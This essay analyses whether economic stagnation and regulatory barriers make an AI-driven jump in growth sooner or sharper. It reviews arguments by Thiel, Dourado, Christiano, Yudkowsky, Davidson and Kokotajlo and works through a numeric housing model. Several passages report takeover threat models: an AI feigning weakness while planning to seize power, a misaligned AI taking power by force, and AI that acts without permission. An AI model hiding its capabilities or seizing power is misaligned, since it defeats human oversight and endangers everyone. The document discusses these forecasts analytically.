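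Investors can overspend on a new technology even when growth is fast. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, one of the two periods of fast growth since the war, they paid for far too much fibre-optic cable. In The Spectator's interview *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), Thiel compares AI with that boom when asked whether AI is a bubble.

He also says that AI's demand for capital could push interest rates up, which suggests another test. Rates should be low if investors are buying AI because other investments are poor, but should rise if they are borrowing and selling other assets because AI looks so good. Rates have been higher during the AI boom than in the decade before it, which fits the second explanation better. This is weak evidence, though, because central banks raised rates after 2021 mainly to fight inflation.

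Slow growth may still have made the AI boom larger. Once AI looked promising, weak prospects elsewhere would have led investors to put a larger share of their money into it. It's hard to say how much larger the boom became, because there is no fast-growing world with the same AI for comparison.

### Thiel's case for accepting the risks

Thiel makes the best-known argument that stagnation is a reason to press ahead with AI. He sets out most of it in a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, and the rest in The Spectator:

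1. Outside computing, technological progress has been slow since the 1970s.
2. When the economy doesn't grow, people can get ahead only by taking from each other, which makes politics nastier and inequality harder to bear.
3. Stagnation also can't last, because government deficits, student debt and the training of so many PhDs all assume a great deal of future growth.
4. AI may be the only source of growth available.
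5. If so, people would be "out of our minds not to take it", despite its drawbacks.

Inherited wealth is his clearest example of the second step. In a fast-growing economy, most wealth has yet to be created, so inheriting existing wealth matters less. In a stagnant one, he thinks inheritance could become the main factor in how well a young person does.

Thiel is less enthusiastic about AI than this conclusion suggests. He expects a few large companies to capture much of the gain, thinks AI will replace workers more than it helps them, and doubts it is big enough to solve the American budget deficit. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s and wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation. He was also an early investor in OpenAI, so he has an interest in the outcome.

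He also accepts that technology can be dangerous. He thinks people had good reason to fear nuclear weapons, and that this fear slowly spread through the culture and helped cause the stagnation. But he thinks a society without growth is dangerous too, and that people overlook that danger.

The second step is plausible, but his evidence is mostly that American inequality rose during the slow decades, and he blames globalisation for part of that rise. His prediction that AI will have "a zero sum feel to a lot of people" is also a serious problem for the argument. If AI enriches a few companies and replaces workers, people could feel they are fighting over a fixed amount even while output grows.

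The fourth step is weaker. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to the Douthat interview, argues that small advances often combine into transformative ones, which would mean that growth has more sources than Thiel allows. Thiel himself says that new cures and new kinds of nuclear power need some deregulation, so a government that fears stagnation could start by deregulating those fields instead of accepting more risk from AI.

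The argument also depends on how powerful AI turns out to be. If it is only as important as the internet, it might bring another decade of good growth, which is worth some risk but not a catastrophic one. An AI powerful enough to end stagnation permanently would be worth much more, but its risks would probably be greater too.

### Whether stagnation makes governments keener on AI

Thiel's argument is about what people should do, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that stagnant countries will embrace AI. His own account of the stagnation suggests they won't. If fear of technology caused it, that fear is strong in a stagnant society, which will probably want to restrict AI as well.

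Thiel has recently put this worry in religious terms. Fortune (2026) reports that he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, repeated them near the Vatican in March, and has co-authored two essays on the Antichrist for *First Things*, a Catholic journal. Thiel says the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety". In secular terms, he fears that people will give up technological progress, and much of their freedom, to a government that promises to protect them. If slow growth reliably made voters more willing to take risks, he would have little reason to warn about this.

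Some governments present AI as an answer to slow growth or scarce labour. President Trump has promised that it will bring back the boom of the 1990s. Singapore's Manpower Research and Statistics Department says the country has positioned AI as a way to deal with an ageing workforce and a tight labour market. But when the department surveyed 2,560 workplaces between January and March 2026, adoption was still limited and uneven, and most firms were not using AI.

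It's also hard to tell whether slow growth is what motivates politicians to support AI. Presidents promise growth whether the last decade was good or bad, and American leaders have another reason to support AI in their rivalry with China. Permissive policy doesn't require stagnation either, since the American government let the internet develop with little regulation in the 1990s, when the economy was growing fast.

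Slow growth could even turn voters against AI. Workers who lose their jobs in a booming economy can usually find new ones, but when jobs are scarce and wages are flat, they have more to lose and more reason to support restrictions on AI.

### Less money for research and chips

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that faster economic growth brings advanced AI sooner. He wanted slower growth so that safety researchers would have more time to work. He gave 2035 and 2055 as examples of early and late arrival dates, but didn't estimate how long slower growth could delay advanced AI.

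Katja Grace, another researcher, replied that growth is more like slowing time down. If the economy becomes more productive without adding people, each researcher gets more done in a working life, because better tools and services save everyone time. She was questioning which kinds of research benefit most, but her point also supports Yudkowsky's about the speed of AI development, since researchers who get more done each year will reach any given result sooner.

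One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could affect it more than growth does. A cold war between the United States and China, for instance, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. This is a good objection because AI depends on how much money it gets, and a smaller economy can spend more on AI by devoting a larger share of its output to it.

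In the American example, the economy without the slow decades would have about 80% more to spend on AI at the same share of output. To match that, the stagnant economy would have to spend a share 1.8 times as large. A lack of other investments might raise the share somewhat, but the timing of the AI boom suggests that investors were drawn mainly by AI's own progress, which would have attracted them in a fast-growing economy too.

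Slow growth therefore probably delays AI on balance, but the delay could be short. According to Besiroglu's 2023 figure, the computing power used to train AI was doubling every six months. At that pace, it takes only about five months to gain 80% more computing power.

This leaves out the additional research a richer world would have paid for since the 1970s, which would lengthen its lead. But computing largely escaped the slowdown, and some talented engineers may have gone into software because progress in aircraft and reactors had stalled. It isn't obvious that chips would be decades further ahead if the rest of the economy hadn't slowed.

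The delay could become much longer. AI companies have spent more every year by taking a larger share of the economy, but that share can't rise forever. Once it stops rising, their spending can grow only as fast as output, and would take 23 years to double in an economy growing at 3% and 47 years in one growing at 1.5%. If replacing human researchers with AI still required much more spending at that point, slow growth could delay it for decades, unless better chips and algorithms made up the difference.

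### Sooner does not mean sharper

Even if slow growth did make AI arrive sooner, it need not make the break in growth any sharper. An employer short of staff may start with AI that does only part of a job and add more as it improves. The gains then arrive over many years, and growth rises more gradually.

Low wages could have the opposite effect. If workers are cheap, firms wait while AI keeps improving. Once AI becomes cheap enough, many firms may switch at about the same time, so slow growth could make a break both later and sharper. But if the cost of AI halves every year, lower wages delay the switch by only about ten months, too short for many unused improvements to pile up.

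## Whether blocked industries would make AI's effects arrive suddenly

Low wages would delay AI by months, but laws and politics can keep a technology out of an industry for decades. If such obstacles caused much of the stagnation, they may hold back AI as well. AI could then improve for years with little effect on output, until something removed the obstacles and the effects arrived all at once. The obstacles that slowed growth would also have hidden the gradual rise that normally comes before a break.

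### Four industries that software doesn't unblock

Eli Dourado argues that such obstacles exist in *Heretical Thoughts on AI* (2023). He goes through large industries one at a time and asks what AI could do for each, because only large industries can have much effect on total output.

Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of land-use rules set through local politics. Dourado once expected the internet to break estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 American agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. In energy, solar farms, nuclear plants and transmission lines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health, the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per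 patient, and Dourado blames most of the rise on dysfunction in the industry.

He thinks AI has some use in these fields. Software already helps engineers design turbines and aircraft, and AI might find new drugs or battery materials. But a lawsuit can delay a better turbine for as long as it would delay an existing one.

Media, where nobody needs a permit, is the only industry he is sure AI will disrupt. But media makes up only about 2% of world output, and he doubts people want much more of it. As a child in Portugal in the late 1980s, he had two television channels. He now has perhaps a million times as much to read and watch, and thinks another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

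Dourado's list of four large industries is incomplete. He doesn't add up their shares, and he leaves out banks, shops, factories and most office work, where firms need much less permission to use AI. He also acknowledges that he has misjudged a technology before. In 1998, after watching a clip of a surfer at about one frame per second, he decided that online video would never work. He notes that he would still have been right to predict that it wouldn't contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

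Dourado doesn't expect a sudden break. He concludes that without political reform, the stagnation will continue however good AI gets. His argument would support a sudden break only if something removed the obstacles or got around them.

### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky thinks AI will get around the barriers that block industries. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated online whether AI would have a large effect on output before it became powerful enough to end the world.

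Yudkowsky's main forecast is that the world economy will keep growing at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. He thinks bureaucracies block small improvements in modern economies, which reward only improvements clever enough to bypass the bureaucracies. For example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make almost no difference. Similarly, flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. He imagines a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but the technology ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

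In this story the obstacles never go away. AI has little effect on output as long as it needs permission to act, but eventually it becomes able to act without permission.

Christiano expects AI to become steadily more useful in one field after another, with companies investing trillions of dollars along the way. Factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines could all improve, and he found it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries all tend to make the same mistakes, giving the example that none of them has open borders.

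Christiano's argument is stronger than Dourado's because countries differ a lot in what they block. Dourado thinks the United States cannot build high-speed rail, but Japan, France and China have had it for years. One large country allowing AI in its factories and power grid would be enough to visibly raise world output.

Christiano and Yudkowsky identified 10% growth in world output in a single year as a possible sign to look for. Christiano thought it very likely that this would happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true.

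Although Christiano expects a gradual rise, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing. This is the clearest form of the argument about stored-up effects, but it is about AI research, which faces few legal obstacles. A company doesn't need planning permission to let an AI work on its own code, and AI companies already do this.

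Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect a sudden end. He thinks AI may improve abruptly once the loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also thinks an AI planning to seize power might pretend to be weaker than it is. Growth would then stay below what the AI could produce until it no longer needed to hide. Both arguments would be just as strong if productivity had boomed since 1973, so they don't support the claim about stagnation.

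Another of Yudkowsky's arguments does involve stagnation. Thiel believes that innovation slowed partly because people stopped believing in "secrets", meaning things that could be known but aren't yet widely known. Yudkowsky points out that Christiano's gradual rise leaves no room for secrets about AI, because it requires many companies to already know which research will pay off and to be investing in all of it. If Thiel is right about our culture, people may have overlooked a path to powerful AI, and a small team could find it and leap ahead of everyone else.

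That was easier to believe in 2021 than it is now, when so many companies are competing to build the best AI. But there may still be a better approach than the most popular one, even with enormous spending on it.

### Smooth progress with a sudden effect

The commenter who replied to the reader of Dourado's essay was right that slow adoption gives no reason to expect a jump in AI itself. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows.

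AI's economic impact can grow faster or slower than its capabilities. If AI improves quickly but the obstacles to using it wear away over many decades, its impact grows slowly. If better AI gets past the obstacles sooner, its impact grows faster than its capabilities do. Suppose a modest AI system arrives in 2030 and takes ten years to spread, and a far better one arrives in 2036 and takes five. They reach the wider economy in 2040 and 2041, so six years of technical progress affect output within one year.

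In Davidson's extreme case, which is close to Yudkowsky's forecast, regulation prevents almost all of AI's economic effects until an AI with the wrong goals takes power by force.

The stagnation claim is about output, so a jump in output would satisfy it even if AI had improved smoothly. But anyone who had been testing the AI systems would have expected the jump.

Legal delays can last longer than AI takes to improve. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reports Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. A new drug usually spends longer than that in trials. So AI that can do every job might exist before regulators approve the first drugs developed with AI that could do 20% of them.

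Davidson forecasts a fairly abrupt acceleration in output, but his forecast leaves out many such delays. His best guess is that the time the world economy takes to double will fall by a factor of three or four in a single step, perhaps twice, before the changes become more gradual. For example, it could fall from 24 years to eight and then to two. He puts the chance that it will fall by a factor of more than eight in one step at more than 20%.

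He also warns, as Kokotajlo does, that economic figures may lag far behind the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo thinks people could easily lose most of their ability to reduce those dangers before growth speeds up. An AI that only has to defeat its opponents can move faster than a company that has to win over customers.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend. He doesn't claim this settles the matter, and he allows that growth could speed up first. His argument shows that flat output is poor evidence that AI is weak, but it gives no evidence that output will later jump.

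### When one-fifth of the economy improves tenfold

A large improvement in AI can have little effect on total output, as a simple example shows. Suppose 100 workers produce houses. Each house needs one unit of design and four units of construction, and each worker produces one unit of either a year. So 20 people design, 80 build, and they finish 20 houses a year.

AI then makes the designers ten times as productive but does nothing for the builders. If nobody changes jobs, there are 200 designs but still only 20 houses, so output doesn't rise. If most of the designers retrain as builders, each house takes 4.1 years of work instead of 5, and the number of houses rises to about 24, a gain of 22%. If the extra designs were useful without being built, and each kept its old value, total output would rise by 180%.

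If AI then improves tenfold again, making designers 100 times as productive as they were at the start, the number of houses rises by only about another 2%. Someone who looked only at the number of houses would conclude that AI had stopped improving.

Suppose builders could also be ten times as productive with AI and robots, but the law forbids it. If the government lifts the ban and everyone adapts at once, the 100 workers' output rises more than eightfold in a single year, from 24 houses to 200.

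If the government instead opens a twentieth of construction work to AI each year, output grows as follows.

| Year of reform | Houses built | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | – |
| 1 | 26 | 5% |
| 5 | 31 | 6% |
| 10 | 43 | 8% |
| 15 | 71 | 13% |
| 20 | 200 | 36% |

Growth averages 11% a year over the 20 years, but most of the gain comes at the end. The work that is still closed makes up a growing share of the time needed to build a house, so opening each further slice of it cuts that time by a larger percentage. Even a steady reform can therefore end in explosive growth.

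The burst depends on opening all construction work to AI. If an eighth of the work stays closed for good, output levels off at 105 houses and growth never gets above 17% a year. Powerful groups are likely to defend the last few protected jobs hardest, so reform may well stop before all the work is open.

In this example, AI's effects could be "stored up" in the sense that better AI adds almost nothing to output while the ban lasts but raises the output that would be possible without it. If AI could make builders 100 times as productive by the time the ban ends, output could rise 80-fold instead of eightfold.

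The full gain would take far longer than a year to arrive, because someone has to make the robots and the bricks. In the growth model Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay as they are. Governments can repeal laws quickly, so the part of the gain that needs only better decisions might come soon, but the rest would have to wait for investment.

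### Where the gains have appeared so far

In at least one respect, AI has progressed faster since 2021 than Christiano expected. He and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with no unusual change in world output.

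Revenue fits Christiano's forecast better. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), a forum post that relies on second-hand reports, puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200–300% for OpenAI and around 800% for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter and was approaching $45 billion a year by early May 2026. This is the kind of visible rise Christiano had in mind, but $45 billion is still less than 0.2% of American GDP, even using the 2022 figure.

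The speed of this growth may matter more than its size. In the earlier example, takeoff was slow by Christiano's test when AI output tripled every year and fast when it grew tenfold. OpenAI's growth in 2025 was close to the lower figure and Anthropic's to the higher one, but either pace would have to last until AI rivalled everything people produce, and growth this fast rarely lasts once a company gets large. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI contributes because, as Yudkowsky noted in the debate, competing companies may earn much less than the value they create.

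The survey of executives found that most firms still make only shallow use of AI. Dourado's obstacles don't explain this very well, because the law rarely stops an ordinary company from using AI to write reports, answer customers or check invoices. If gains are small in these tasks too, the likelier causes are that firms need time to reorganise, that AI still makes too many mistakes, or that people still limit how fast the rest of the work gets done. Firms usually solve such problems one at a time, so AI's effects should build up gradually.

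His arithmetic about small industries is sounder. Software, the field where AI has advanced furthest, is about as small as media. Suppose the two make up 4% of an economy and AI makes both ten times as productive. If the rest of the economy needs their output in fixed proportion to its own, and workers can change jobs, total output rises by less than 4%. Spread over ten years, that adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to spot in the productivity figures.

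### Stored up or lost

Output in the blocked industries could be flat either because the obstacles are delaying AI's effects or because those effects will never come. Evidence from places where an obstacle has been removed would do more to distinguish the two.

Barriers to two technologies fell suddenly during the pandemic. Researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades without getting one approved. In 2020 governments urgently funded them, regulators authorised the first ones within a year, and billions of doses followed. This was a clear case of a stored-up effect arriving suddenly. Governments also loosened the rules for seeing a doctor by video, but the opportunity that had existed for years turned out to be small. Dourado describes the result as "modest telemedicine service".

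We could also look at whether unused inventions are piling up. If AI keeps finding drugs that pass their early tests and then wait years for a full trial, faster trials would release a backlog of treatments. But if the delays lead drug companies to look for fewer drugs, most of this backlog would never form. General-purpose AI has less of this problem than earlier inventions did, because companies will keep improving it for programmers and office workers even if other industries are blocked, and the same systems may later be able to plan a building site or run a power grid.

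Comparing countries is probably the best test. Suppose one country lets AI companies build, drive and treat patients while a similarly wealthy one does not. If output in the permissive country quickly pulls ahead, rules were the main obstacle, and the stricter country would gain a lot by relaxing them. If the two grow at about the same rate, the difficulty of the work itself is limiting growth, and deregulation won't produce a jump.

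Obstacles may also get stronger as AI improves. An estate agent has more reason to fight an AI that could replace her than a weak one. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues that without suitable competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI may not cause a take-off in growth.

Blocked industries would produce a sharp break only if the obstacles held AI back for years and then disappeared within a few years. The rules Dourado describes have survived several waves of new technology, which is a reason to expect them to survive another. If they are lifted, they will probably be lifted at different times in different industries and countries, so the effects will be spread out.

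Without these obstacles, AI's effects would start earlier, build up as the technology improved, and face fewer limits on how large they could eventually become. Blocked industries therefore probably make an AI-driven break in growth less likely, although a break that got past them could be sharper. The exception is an AI that ignores the rules altogether. If Yudkowsky is right, such an AI would kill everyone, so people would not see any later growth.
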